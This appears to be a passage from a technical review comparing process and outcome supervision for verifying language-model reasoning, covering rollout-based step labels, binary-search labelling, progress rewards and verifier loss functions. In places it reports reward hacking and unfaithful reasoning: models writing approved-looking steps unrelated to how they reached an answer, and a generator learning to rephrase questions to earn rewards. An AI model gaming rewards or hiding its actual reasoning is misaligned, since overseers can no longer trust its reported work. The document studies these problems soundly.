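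Good evidence supports the argument's premise that rewarding outcomes leaves room for unsound reasoning. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), people checked models' solutions to 146 olympiad-level problems. The models reached the right answer on 117, but only 49.6% of those solutions had sound reasoning. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, none of the 13 solutions with correct answers had sound reasoning.

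*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examined chains that jump to the right answer through a disconnected step. When models had to answer without any reasoning, the correct answer was often among their top candidates, especially for problems where such jumps had occurred. Much of the explanation seems to be that the models memorised the answers during pretraining.

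The problem is less common on easier material. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found very few mismatches between answer and reasoning on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, though the judge was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rather than a person. Mismatches were frequent when models had to choose the better of two responses, because the right choice is easy to guess. Gemini 2.5 Pro itself gave a correct preference with a flawed critique at a rate of 26.1%.

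There is less evidence that process supervision solves the problem. Lightman and colleagues did not train a generator with their PRM, and they graded the selected solutions only by final answer. Their negative alignment tax therefore applies to choosing among finished solutions. Uesato and colleagues did train generators. They started from a generator trained on human-written solutions and reached a trace error of 3.4% using an ORM's scores and 3.8% using a PRM's, so the human step labels gave no measurable advantage.

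Rewarding steps can even make the whole chain worse. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K. Rewarding steps that matched a reference calculation gave 63.7% accuracy, against 53.8% for rewarding final answers. But in a sample of 45 problems, only 22% of the step-rewarded chains were logically valid as a whole, against 40% of the answer-rewarded chains. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the step-rewarded chains as more valid. The sample is small, and a program rather than a person judged the steps, but the result illustrates the risk that a model could earn rewards for steps that do not fit together.

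The argument also rests on the assumptions that people can judge the steps and that the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer. Uesato and colleagues question both. Judging the steps in a computer chip's design takes expert knowledge, but measuring the finished chip's power consumption does not. Most of a language model's computation happens inside the network, so its written reasoning need not describe that computation. For example, a model that has memorised an answer could learn to write steps that people approve of without using those steps to reach the answer.

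### What theory proves about outcome supervision

Many researchers assumed that outcome supervision must need far more data, because a learner has to work out from one total which steps mattered. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under certain conditions the difference is modest. In their model, a chain has $H$ steps, and taking action $a_h$ in situation $s_h$ earns a true reward $r^*(s_h, a_h)$. With process supervision, the learner sees each reward. With outcome supervision, it sees only the total:

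$$R = \sum_{h=1}^{H} r^*(s_h, a_h)$$

The learner has a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions and picks the one, $\hat r$, whose totals fit the observed totals best by least squares. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true total for chains from a generator $\pi$, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the average total according to $\hat r$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant factor,

$$\big|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)\big| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

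where $n$ is the number of labelled chains. The quantity $C$ measures how well the data cover the behaviour of $\pi$. It is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ takes some action in some situation and how often the generator that produced the data did so.

$C$ compares single steps rather than whole chains. Suppose a chain makes ten two-way choices, and the situation at each step does not depend on earlier choices. The choices in the data are random, while $\pi$ always makes the same ten. Then $\pi$ takes each of its actions twice as often as the data do, so $C = 2$, but only 1 in 1,024 chains in the data matches $\pi$ at all ten steps. If learning required whole matching chains, the amount of data needed would grow exponentially with chain length. The theorem shows that it grows only polynomially, as it does for standard methods with process supervision. Jia and colleagues conclude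 that any gap in practice probably comes from limitations of the training algorithms.

The proof assumes that the outcome is the sum of the true step rewards, that $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true reward function, and that the learner works from a fixed set of chains with good coverage. It does not conflict with the experiments on MATH, for several reasons:

- A polynomial factor can be large. For a fixed error, the bound on $n$ grows with $H^3$, which is 1,000 for a ten-step chain. The theorem leaves room for a big practical difference.
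- Coverage is poor for language models, whose situation at each step is the entire prefix. In the example above, the last prefix would record all nine earlier choices, and $C$ would rise from 2 to 1,024. Jia and colleagues note this problem for models that generate text token by token. Process supervision has the same difficulty, so the comparison still holds, but the guarantee is weak for both.
- Human step labels contain information that an answer key lacks. The theorem compares one reward shown in parts with the same reward shown as a total. If the reward is for a matching answer, chain D deserves full reward, and no number of such labels will reveal its mistake.
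- The bound applies to a generator's average total. It does not guarantee that $\hat r$ finds the faulty step in a particular chain, which is what a PRM is for.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extend the equivalence to learners that gather their own data, again assuming good coverage. They also construct two-step problems, described by $d$ numbers, where the equivalence fails. In these problems, a learner needs on the order of $d^2$ attempts if it receives each reward separately, but exponentially many in $d$ if it receives only the total.

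Jia and colleagues also examine step rewards computed from outcomes, which many developers use in place of human labels. Developers can reward a step by the chance of success after it, or by how much it changes that chance, called the advantage. Jia and colleagues prove that training a generator to maximise the advantage leads to the same best behaviour as training it on the true reward, while rewarding the chance of success can favour worse behaviour.

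### Learning to check steps from outcome labels

A recent experiment supports the idea that the training method matters as much as the labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write out its check of a chain, label every step and then judge the whole chain. Training rewarded only the final judgement. With 3,200 labelled chains, a 4B model's score rose from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a verifier can find the first wrong step or recognise that there is none. A 7B PRM trained on PRM800K scored 56.5. The 4B model's improvement shows that outcome labels can teach a verifier to locate mistakes, but the comparison with the PRM does not show that they are better than step labels, because the PRM uses an older base model.

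Fan and colleagues also derive when this should work. Let $Z$ be the written check, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ the true outcome, and $R$ the model's internal representation of the chain before it writes anything. If the final judgement is wrong with probability $P_e$, then

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

The left side is the information about the steps that the written check adds. On the right, $H$ now stands for uncertainty, and $H_b(P_e)$ is the uncertainty of an event with probability $P_e$. The check must therefore contain information about the steps if the outcome is hard to judge at a glance, the final judgement is usually right, and the step labels nearly determine the outcome. The last condition often holds in mathematics, but less so when faulty chains can easily reach the right answer. On tasks for AI agents, where the result can still be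 right after a bad step, the same training raised the model's accuracy at finding the first error only from 43.7% to 49.1%.

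## Producing step labels without human annotators

Human annotators wrote the 800,000 step labels in PRM800K, and few developers can afford to repeat that work. Developers can produce labels more cheaply by having a language model finish partial chains and checking the final answers against an answer key. Researchers have developed most such methods on mathematics problems with known answers.

### Labels from rollouts

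Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, a program gives a language model, the completer, the question and the chain up to and including that step. The completer writes $K$ continuations, or rollouts, and the program compares their final answers $a_1, \dots, a_K$ with the correct answer $a^*$. The step then gets one of two labels:

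$$y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}(a_j = a^*) \qquad\qquad y_{\text{hard}} = \max_j\, \mathbb{1}(a_j = a^*)$$

The soft label is the share of rollouts that succeed. The hard label is 1 if any rollout succeeds and 0 if none does.

In chain C from the pencil problem, step 1 is 3 × 8 = 24. With $K = 8$, if seven of the eight rollouts from this step reach the right answer, 16, its soft label is 0.875 and its hard label is 1. Step 2 puts the delivery before the sale. If no rollout from step 2 reaches 16, both of its labels are 0, and the labels mark step 2 as the first error, as a human reader would.

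Eight rollouts give only a rough estimate. If the completer's true success rate from a step is $p$, the soft label has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$, and the hard label is 1 with probability $1-(1-p)^K$:

| True success rate | Standard error of the soft label | Chance that the hard label is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.18 | 99.6% |
| 30% | 0.16 | 94% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 57% |
| 2% | 0.05 | 15% |

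With eight rollouts per step and a true success rate of 50%, the soft label (the fraction of rollouts that reach the correct answer) falls between 0.25 and 0.75 about 93% of the time. Halving its standard error takes four times as many rollouts. The hard label marks a step as correct if any rollout reaches the correct answer, so when the completer succeeds one time in ten, the step is marked correct about 57% of the time.

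More rollouts make soft labels more precise, but they also make a hard label of 1 more likely for every step from which success is possible. Wang, Li and colleagues saw this effect when they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With a 70B completer, the hard labels were 86% accurate at four rollouts and became less accurate with more, because more wrong steps were labelled correct. The soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels. Verifiers trained on the two kinds performed about equally well, and the researchers used hard labels because they fit an ordinary language-modelling setup, with one special token for each label.

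The full dataset has about 170,000 GSM8K solutions and 270,000 MATH solutions, with eight rollouts per step from a 7B completer. Larger completers gave better labels, and a completer gave markedly worse labels when its training data did not include the questions whose solutions it had to finish.

### Finding the first error by binary search

Running rollouts from every step takes a lot of compute. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) reduce the compute needed in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* with OmegaPRM, an algorithm that searches only for the first error. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that once a chain contains an error, it may be ambiguous what makes a further step correct, which is a reason to leave later steps unlabelled.

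Suppose a chain of eight steps ends in a wrong answer. The program first runs rollouts from the end of step 4. If any succeeds, it treats the first four steps as correct and searches the second half. If all fail, it searches the first half. In an example from the paper, the success rate is 0.25 after step 4, 0.5 after step 6 and 0 after step 7, so step 7 is the first error. With eight rollouts per check, this search takes 24 rollouts, while checking each of the first seven steps would take 56. The difference grows with the length of the chain, because the number of checks in the search rises with the logarithm of the number of steps.

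The search works only if at least one rollout succeeds from every prefix before the error and no rollout succeeds from any prefix that contains it. If step 3 is wrong but one rollout from step 4 still reaches the correct answer, the program marks steps 1 to 4 as correct and places the first error at a later step. When a program checks every step separately, a rollout that succeeds by chance makes only one label wrong.

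OmegaPRM also stores its rollouts and searches them in turn, so the chains for one problem form a tree with shared beginnings. It favours rollouts that end wrongly after a promising start, much as Lightman and colleagues sent convincing wrong answers to their labellers. Part of a rollout's priority is

$$0.5^{\,1-c} \times 0.9^{\,\ell/500}$$

where $c$ is the success rate of the prefix it starts from and $\ell$ is its length in tokens. A wrong rollout of 500 tokens scores 0.76 if its prefix usually succeeds ($c = 0.75$) and 0.54 if it usually fails ($c = 0.25$). With the same computation, Luo and colleagues obtained 200,000 labels by checking every step and 15 million with OmegaPRM. They also removed questions that were too easy or too hard for the completer, to reduce the number of wrong labels.

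### Correctness and chance of success

Rollouts measure something different from what human labellers judge. Whether a step is correct depends on the question and the reasoning so far. The chance of success also depends on the model that continues the chain. If $s$ is the prefix, $a$ the step and $\pi$ the model writing the rest, that chance is

$$Q^{\pi}(s, a) = \Pr(\text{final answer is correct} \mid s, a, \text{continuation by } \pi)$$

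The soft label estimates $Q^\pi$, and the hard label estimates whether it is above zero. Neither directly estimates whether the step is correct. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish PRMs, which evaluate the current step, from value models, which predict future success. They conclude that a verifier trained on rollout labels is largely a value model.

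The two measures disagree when the completer recovers from a mistake. Suppose a strong reasoning model continues chain C after the wrong second step. In six of eight rollouts, it starts again with the delivery after the sale and reaches 16. The wrong step gets a soft label of 0.75 and a hard label of 1. The measures also disagree when two errors cancel without being corrected, as in chain D.

On a hard problem, a correct step can get a low label. Suppose the first step of an olympiad solution makes the right substitution, but the completer finishes the solution correctly from there only 2% of the time. All eight rollouts then fail with probability $0.98^8$, or about 85%, in which case both labels are 0. A better completer would make such errors rarer, but it would also recover from more mistakes and so give high labels to more incorrect steps.

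### Rollouts, a model judge and human labels

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, tested how much this matters by training 7B verifiers on step labels from different sources. For one dataset, they labelled 860,000 chains using eight rollouts per step. For another, they had the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judge every step of the same chains. They also trained verifiers on the public Math-Shepherd data and on PRM800K.

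The scores on the right come from ProcessBench. Each is the harmonic mean of a verifier's accuracy on faulty chains and its accuracy on sound ones. Omni-MATH is ProcessBench's set of olympiad-level problems.

| Source of labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench average | GSM8K part | Omni-MATH part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 | 62.5 | 7.7 |
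| Rollouts (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 |
| Model judge (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 |
| Human labels (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 |

Human labels gave by far the best error detection with the fewest samples, even though they cover only MATH problems. The human-labelled chains differ from the others, however, so the cleanest comparison is between rollout labels and judge labels on the Qwen data. The verifier trained on rollout labels did better on grade-school problems and much worse on olympiad ones. On Omni-MATH, it accepted only 54.4% of the sound chains, against 95.4% for the verifier trained on the judge's labels. This is consistent with the completer often failing after correct steps. The verifier trained on the Math-Shepherd data erred the other way, accepting 95.0% of the sound chains but locating only 4.0% of the errors.

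By contrast, the four verifiers are within 1.6 points of each other on best-of-8 accuracy. The Qwen rollouts come first, but all four verifiers do worse than majority voting, which scores 66.2%. Best-of-8 counts only final answers, so a verifier that predicts success can do well on it without finding errors.

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods. They kept a chain only if the rollouts and the judge's labels placed the first error at the same step, which left about 40% of the 860,000 chains. On ProcessBench, a verifier trained on these chains clearly outperformed the one trained on rollouts alone and roughly matched the one trained on all the judge's labels.

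They used the same filter on a larger collection to train their final verifiers. The 7B version averaged 73.5 on ProcessBench, while the 72B judge that helped filter its data scored 61.2. So the verifier did more than copy the judge, although it had the advantage of starting from a model specialised in mathematics.

The filter also affected how hard and soft labels compared. Before filtering 3 million samples down to 1.5 million, the researchers found little difference between them. Afterwards, hard labels were substantially better. The researchers suggest this is because many correct steps have soft labels below 1, which makes them harder to distinguish from incorrect steps. Counting a step as correct if at least one of its eight rollouts succeeded worked best. The researchers also tried thresholds from more than one success to more than seven, and each stricter threshold made the verifier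 worse.

Luo and colleagues had found the reverse. On a small set of MATH steps, their verifier classified 70.1% correctly after training on soft labels and 63.3% after training on hard ones. They had no second method to filter out labeling mistakes, and a soft label does less harm when a single lucky rollout reaches the right answer from a wrong step. The better choice probably depends on how noisy the labels are.

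### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, accept that rollouts measure the chance of success and ask how to use that chance better. Their aim is to help a generator reach correct answers, and they argue that trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps can sometimes do so. They score a step by its advantage, the change it makes in the chance of success:

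$$A^{\mu}(s_h, a_h) = Q^{\mu}(s_h, a_h) - Q^{\mu}(s_{h-1}, a_{h-1})$$

Here $a_h$ is step number $h$, $s_h$ is its prefix, and $\mu$ is the prover, a separate model that writes the rollouts.

The change matters when a program compares steps from different prefixes. Suppose that one step lowers the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55, and another raises it from 0.30 to 0.50. The chance of success alone favours the first continuation, 0.55 against 0.50, although its latest step did harm. The researchers add the two measures together and score a step as

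$$Q^{\pi}(s_h, a_h) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s_h, a_h)$$

where $\pi$ is the generator and $\alpha$ sets the weight on progress. If the generator and prover have the same success rates in this example and $\alpha = 1$, the totals are 0.50 and 0.70, and the helpful step wins.

The prover should be neither too weak nor too strong. A weak prover fails from almost any step and a strong one succeeds from almost any step, so the advantages are close to zero in both cases. Using the generator as its own prover adds nothing in reinforcement learning, because the usual algorithm already computes the generator's advantages from the final outcomes.

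One convenient prover runs the generator $K$ times and succeeds if any attempt does. Its chance of success is $1 - (1 - Q^\pi)^K$. Consider a good step from which the generator succeeds 30% of the time and a bad one from which it succeeds 10% of the time:

| Attempts by the prover | Success after the good step | Success after the bad step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
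| 4 | 76% | 34% | 42 points |
| 32 | over 99.9% | 97% | 3 points |

In a search experiment with a 2B generator, four attempts also worked better than two or 32. A prover can even be weaker than the generator. For a 27B generator, a 9B prover gave better results than the 27B model itself. Setlur and colleagues explain this with a bound, proved in a simplified setting, under which the generator improves more if the prover's advantages vary widely across the generator's possible steps, and less if they conflict with the generator's own advantages.

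Accuracy was more than 8% higher when progress scores guided a step-by-step search than when an ORM chose among finished chains. Most of that gain seems to come from guiding the search, because using the new verifier only to rank finished chains improved on the ORM by about 4% with a 9B generator. In reinforcement learning, adding progress scores to outcome rewards raised accuracy by more than 7% over outcome rewards alone. When the researchers instead rewarded steps by a strong prover's chance of success, the generator learned only to rephrase the question. The prover could succeed from any rephrasing, so each one earned a high reward.

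Progress labels are noisier than the success-rate estimates they are computed from. If both success rates are near 50% and each is estimated from eight independent rollouts, the difference between the estimates has a standard error of about 0.25, which would hide most real changes. The researchers found that sampling more chains worked better with a small budget, while running more rollouts per prefix worked better with a large one.

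### Step scores from the log-ratio of two models

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, avoid rollouts entirely. They train a verifier on final-answer labels, as for an ORM, but define its score for a whole chain $y$ by comparing two language models:

$$r_\theta(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

$\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from the start of training, and $\beta$ is a constant. Training makes $\pi_\theta$ assign more probability than $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to chains with right answers and less to chains with wrong ones.

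The probability of a chain is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the logarithm turns the chain's score into a sum. The share belonging to step $y_t$, given the steps $y_{<t}$ before it, is

$$r_\theta^t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

With the researchers' value of $\beta = 0.05$, a step scores −0.115 if training has made it one-tenth as likely and 0.035 if training has made it twice as likely.

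A theorem in the paper links these scores to rollouts. The total up to step $t$, written $q^t$, equals a kind of average of the final score over all the ways in which the reference model might continue:

$$q^t = \beta \log\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid y_{\le t})}\big[e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta}\big]$$

This is the ordinary average when $\beta$ is very large, which corresponds to a soft label, and the maximum when $\beta$ is close to zero, which corresponds to a hard label. Yuan and colleagues argue that hard labels overestimate the chance of success and that soft labels underestimate it when the completer is weak, so a value in between could be more accurate. However, the equation holds for any pair of language models, even untrained ones, and it averages the verifier's own scores rather than true outcomes, so it cannot guarantee that the step scores are right.

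The experiments used 33,000 mathematics questions with eight solutions each. The researchers measured best-of-N accuracy on MATH-500 for three generators, ranking each chain by its lowest step score. The best version, trained with a pairwise loss, averaged 50.4%, against 47.8% for a verifier trained on rollout labels for the same data. Training the pairwise version further on the rollout labels did not improve it. The original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model, with no verifier training, reached 45.8% when the researchers used its probabilities as scores, so training on outcomes added only 4.6 percentage points.

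These results concern final answers, and there is less evidence that the step scores locate mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested two public verifiers built by this method. Both averaged about 31 on ProcessBench and accepted fewer than half of the error-free GSM8K chains.

### Shifts towards the right answer

A language model's own probabilities can also provide the labels for an ordinary PRM. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, measure how a step changes the probability of the correct answer $A$ and of $M$ wrong answers $\tilde A_1, \dots, \tilde A_M$. For a question $q$ and step $s_i$, the score is

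$$r_i = \log \frac{p(A \mid q, s_i)}{p(A \mid q)} \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log \frac{p(\tilde A_m \mid q, s_i)}{p(\tilde A_m \mid q)}$$

Each logarithm is a pointwise mutual information, a measure of how much seeing the step tells the model about that particular answer.

In the pencil problem, suppose the only wrong answer is 14, and the model initially gives 16 a probability of 0.4 and 14 a probability of 0.1. After the correct step "24 ÷ 2 = 12 remain", the probabilities become 0.8 and 0.02, and the score is $\log 2 - \log 0.2 = 2.30$. If the model instead takes the wrong step "before the sale the shop has 28", they become 0.2 and 0.4, and the score is $\log 0.5 - \log 4 = -2.08$.

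The wrong answers are hard negatives, plausible enough that the model might give them. The method samples four from the model. If the model keeps answering correctly, the method creates wrong answers by simple edits such as changing a sign. It averages the score over four wordings of the prompt because the probabilities are sensitive to wording.

Including wrong answers in the score was essential. One test measured how often a verifier scores a random correct step above a random incorrect one, where guessing gives 0.5. Verifiers trained on the full score reached 0.765, compared with 0.725 when the score used only the wrong answers and 0.419, worse than guessing, when it left them out. A step can make the right answer more probable by making any answer of that kind more probable, and subtracting the change for wrong answers removes this effect.

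The paper also presents the score as an approximation to the Jeffreys divergence, which measures how far the step changes the model's distribution over answers. The derivation assumes the correct answer is a typical sample of the model's output after the step, which is false when the step is misleading. The scores also run from about −3 to 3, and a divergence is never negative, so the derivation doesn't account for the negative scores, though the formula makes sense without it.

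Another limitation is that the median step gets the label 0.5 whatever share of the steps is correct, because the researchers turn scores into labels by centring them on the median and compressing them to between 0 and 1.

### Comparing cost and accuracy

*SCAN* (2025) names heavy computation and a high rate of wrong labels as the two main problems with rollout labelling. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the computation with a ten-step chain, for which eight rollouts per step make 80 extra chains, while an outcome label needs none. The savings reported below are all relative to rollouts from every step, but they come from different models and measure different things.

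| Method | What it needs for each question | Reported cost relative to rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| OmegaPRM | Final answer | 75 times as many labels for the same computation |
| Progress under a prover | Final answer | 1.17 times the labelling time |
| Log-ratio of two models | Final answer | About 1/39 of the computation, including training |
| Contrastive mutual information | Final answer and some wrong answers | 16% of the labelling time |
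| Comparison with a reference solution | Full worked solution | 38% of the labelling time |

Contrastive mutual information cuts generated tokens by 98%. It reduces labelling time by a smaller percentage because the labelling model still has to process every step and evaluate each answer.

Lee and colleagues compared three of these labelling methods on the same 80,000 chains. Verifiers trained on rollout labels averaged 27.7 on ProcessBench, against 34.6 for contrastive mutual information and 36.6 for progress. The contrastive and progress scores are noisy at the first step, when the model is still far from an answer. Using rollouts for that step and contrastive scores for the rest gave 36.8 and took 30% of the time needed for full rollout labelling. These averages are all well below the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues obtained from human labels, though they used a different and larger base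 model.

The last method in the table is *SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2026). In one pass, a language model reads a chain next to a worked solution, matches each step to the relevant parts of the solution, and explains whether the step is correct. The researchers checked labels from SPARE and from rollouts, both using an 8B model, against human labels for 30 GSM8K and 56 MATH examples. On GSM8K, SPARE labelled 87.5% of the steps correctly and rollouts 87.3%. On MATH, the figures were 76.2% and 76.4%.

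The two methods had nearly equal totals but made quite different errors. Among steps that match a single part of the worked solution, rollouts identified only 67% of the correct steps, compared with 84% for SPARE, but 85% of the incorrect steps, compared with 70% for SPARE. Rollouts did worst on correct steps that combine several parts of the solution, identifying only 51% of them. Rizvi and colleagues suggest combining the two methods but did not test this. The agreement filter used for the Qwen verifiers similarly combines rollouts with a judge, but the judge is not given a worked solution.

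Some sources of step labels do not depend on final answers. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes FOVER, which takes step labels from formal verification tools, and ActPRM, which sends a step to human annotators only when the automatic signals are uncertain.

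## Loss functions that score chains singly or against each other

Labels from any of these sources can be used to train a verifier with either a pointwise loss, such as binary cross-entropy, or a contrastive loss, which compares the scores of a correct item and an incorrect one. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores for one question, so a contrastive loss seems the natural choice. In experiments, verifiers trained with a contrastive loss have often, but not always, selected better chains than those trained with cross-entropy. Their scores are also harder to use for anything except ranking.

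### Four loss functions

In the formulas below, $s$ is the verifier's raw score, which can be any real number. The logistic function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. The raw scores of a correct chain and an incorrect chain for the same question are $s^+$ and $s^-$. The formulas also apply to two possible next steps after the same prefix.

In terms of raw scores, the total binary cross-entropy for one correct and one incorrect chain is

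$$\ell_{\text{CE}} = \log\big(1+e^{-s^+}\big) + \log\big(1+e^{s^-}\big)$$

Each term contains only one score, so a chain can be used in training without a partner.

The pairwise logistic loss depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$\ell_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma(s^+ - s^-) = \log\big(1+e^{-(s^+-s^-)}\big)$$

The pairwise loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one competitor beats another is the logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference in their strengths. Training raises the modelled probability that the correct chain beats the incorrect one.

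This loss needs only a preference between two chains, so it also works when nobody can label either chain on its own. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, trained a verifier on 103,000 pairs in which both chains had the right final answer. A language model had judged which chain in each pair had the better reasoning, considering efficiency as well as validity. In the pencil problem, such a judge could prefer the sound chain A to the faulty chain D.

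The max-margin loss sets a target $m$ for the gap:

$$\ell_{\text{margin}} = \max\big(0,\; m - (s^+ - s^-)\big)$$

The max-margin loss is zero once the correct chain's score leads the incorrect chain's by $m$, and the pair then has no effect on training. The pairwise logistic loss never reaches zero, so it keeps widening the gap, but more weakly as the gap grows. Khalifa and colleagues used a max-margin loss for the verifier in GRACE.

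A listwise softmax loss compares one correct chain with $K$ incorrect ones at once:

$$\ell_{\text{list}} = -\log \frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j^-}}$$

With a single incorrect chain, this loss is the pairwise logistic loss. With more, the highest-scoring incorrect chains have the most influence. Suppose the correct chain scores 2.0 and three incorrect ones score 1.5, 0 and −1. The loss is 0.583, and the gradients pushing down the three incorrect scores have magnitudes of 0.339, 0.076 and 0.028. About three quarters of the downward push falls on the highest-scoring incorrect chain, called the hard negative.

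The listwise loss has the same form as one version of noise-contrastive estimation, a method for fitting a model without computing the sum that would make its probabilities add up to 1. In that version, the model is trained to pick out one real data point from a set of artificial "noise" points. The ideal score for a point is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability among the data to its probability among the noise, plus an arbitrary constant. For a verifier, correct chains replace the data and the generator's incorrect chains replace the noise. Training doesn't require summing over all the chains the generator could write, which would be impossible.

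### One pair under three losses

If a verifier gives a correct chain a raw score of 2.0 and an incorrect chain 1.5, it ranks them correctly but by a small margin. The table shows the loss for this pair and its gradient with respect to each score, then the same quantities with the scores reversed. Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its gradient, so a score with a negative gradient rises.

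| Loss | Correct 2.0, incorrect 1.5 | Gradients (correct, incorrect) | Correct 1.5, incorrect 2.0 | Gradients (correct, incorrect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.127 + 1.701 = 1.828 | −0.119, +0.818 | 0.201 + 2.127 = 2.328 | −0.182, +0.881 |
| Pairwise logistic | 0.474 | −0.378, +0.378 | 0.974 | −0.622, +0.622 |
| Max-margin, $m = 1$ | 0.5 | −1, +1 | 1.5 | −1, +1 |

Cross-entropy is large even when the order is right, because a raw score of 1.5 corresponds to an 82% probability that the incorrect chain is correct. Most of its gradient therefore lowers that score. Reversing the scores hardly changes the cross-entropy gradients, since neither term depends on which chain scores higher. The pairwise gradient grows by about two thirds when the order is wrong. The max-margin gradient is the same in both cases because the correct chain's score minus the incorrect chain's is below 1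 in both. If the correct chain scored 3.0 and the incorrect one 1.5, the max-margin gradient would be zero and the pairwise gradient would still be 0.182.

Cross-entropy can also fall without the ranking improving. Lowering both scores by 1.75, to 0.25 and −0.25, reduces cross-entropy from 1.828 to 1.152 but leaves the two contrastive losses unchanged.

A verifier trained on single chains can greatly reduce its loss by learning only how difficult each question is. Suppose the generator gets 90% of its chains right on easy questions and 10% right on hard ones. A verifier that gave every chain 0.9 on easy questions and 0.1 on hard ones would have an average cross-entropy of 0.325 per chain, less than half the 0.693 it would get by always answering 0.5. Yet it could not rank two chains for the same question, because it would give both the same score, and its pairwise loss would still be 0.693.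 Training with a pairwise loss therefore does not reward the verifier for learning difficulty alone.

The drawback of a pairwise loss is that a question contributes nothing to it if all its chains are correct or all are incorrect. A verifier trained with cross-entropy can learn from those questions too.

### What a pairwise loss leaves undetermined

Adding a constant $c$ to every score for one question leaves every gap as it was:

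$$(s^+ + c) - (s^- + c) = s^+ - s^-$$

The pairwise and max-margin losses therefore do not change. The listwise loss does not change either, because the factor $e^c$ cancels from the numerator and denominator. The constant can be different for every question, or for every prefix when training compares alternative next steps.

The result from noise-contrastive estimation shows what is missing. With enough data and a sufficiently flexible verifier, the ideal score for a chain $y$ and question $q$ is

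$$s(q,y) = \log\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid q,y)}{P(\text{incorrect}\mid q,y)} \;-\; \log\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid q)}{P(\text{incorrect}\mid q)} \;+\; c(q)$$

The first term is the log-odds that this chain is correct, which is the ideal raw score under cross-entropy. The second term depends only on how often the generator gets the question right, and $c(q)$ is arbitrary. For example, two chains might each have a 50% chance of being correct, one for a question that the generator gets right 90% of the time and the other for a question that it gets right 10% of the time. Both ideally score 0 under cross-entropy, but −2.20 and 2.20, respectively, under a contrastive loss with $c(q) = 0$.

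Ranking the chains for one question is safe because the last two terms are the same for every chain. The loss alone is not enough for three other uses.

*SemOPT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a fixed acceptance threshold to a verifier trained with the pairwise loss. The verifier judges whether a program correctly represents a planning problem described in words. The system accepts the first program if its score, converted by $\sigma$, is above 0.6, and otherwise searches for a better one. In the paper's case study, a correct program scored 0.56 and an incorrect one 0.44. The verifier ranked them correctly, but the threshold would have rejected the correct program if it had come first.

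The researchers chose the cutoff of 0.6 using separate validation problems, and it worked well on average. On the NL4Opt benchmark, it gave 87.9% accuracy with 10.2 model calls per problem, compared with 88.8% and 26.8 calls when the system always searched. Such tuning finds one cutoff that suits most questions, but it cannot correct for a constant that differs from question to question.

Someone might also compare scores across questions, for instance to decide which answers a person should check. A low score could then mean either a bad chain or a low constant for that question.

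A third problem arises when a program combines step scores from different prefixes. Suppose the correct next step scores −1.0 and the incorrect one −3.0 after one prefix, and 2.0 and 1.5 after another. The correct step scores higher in each pair. But if the program ranks chains by their lowest step score, a sound chain containing the −1.0 step ranks below a faulty chain whose lowest score is 1.5. Multiplying the converted scores has the same problem.

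In practice the constants are not completely arbitrary, because one network computes all the scores and similar questions tend to get similar constants. Scores for different questions may therefore be somewhat comparable, but only testing can show how comparable they are.

### Pairwise training on whole chains

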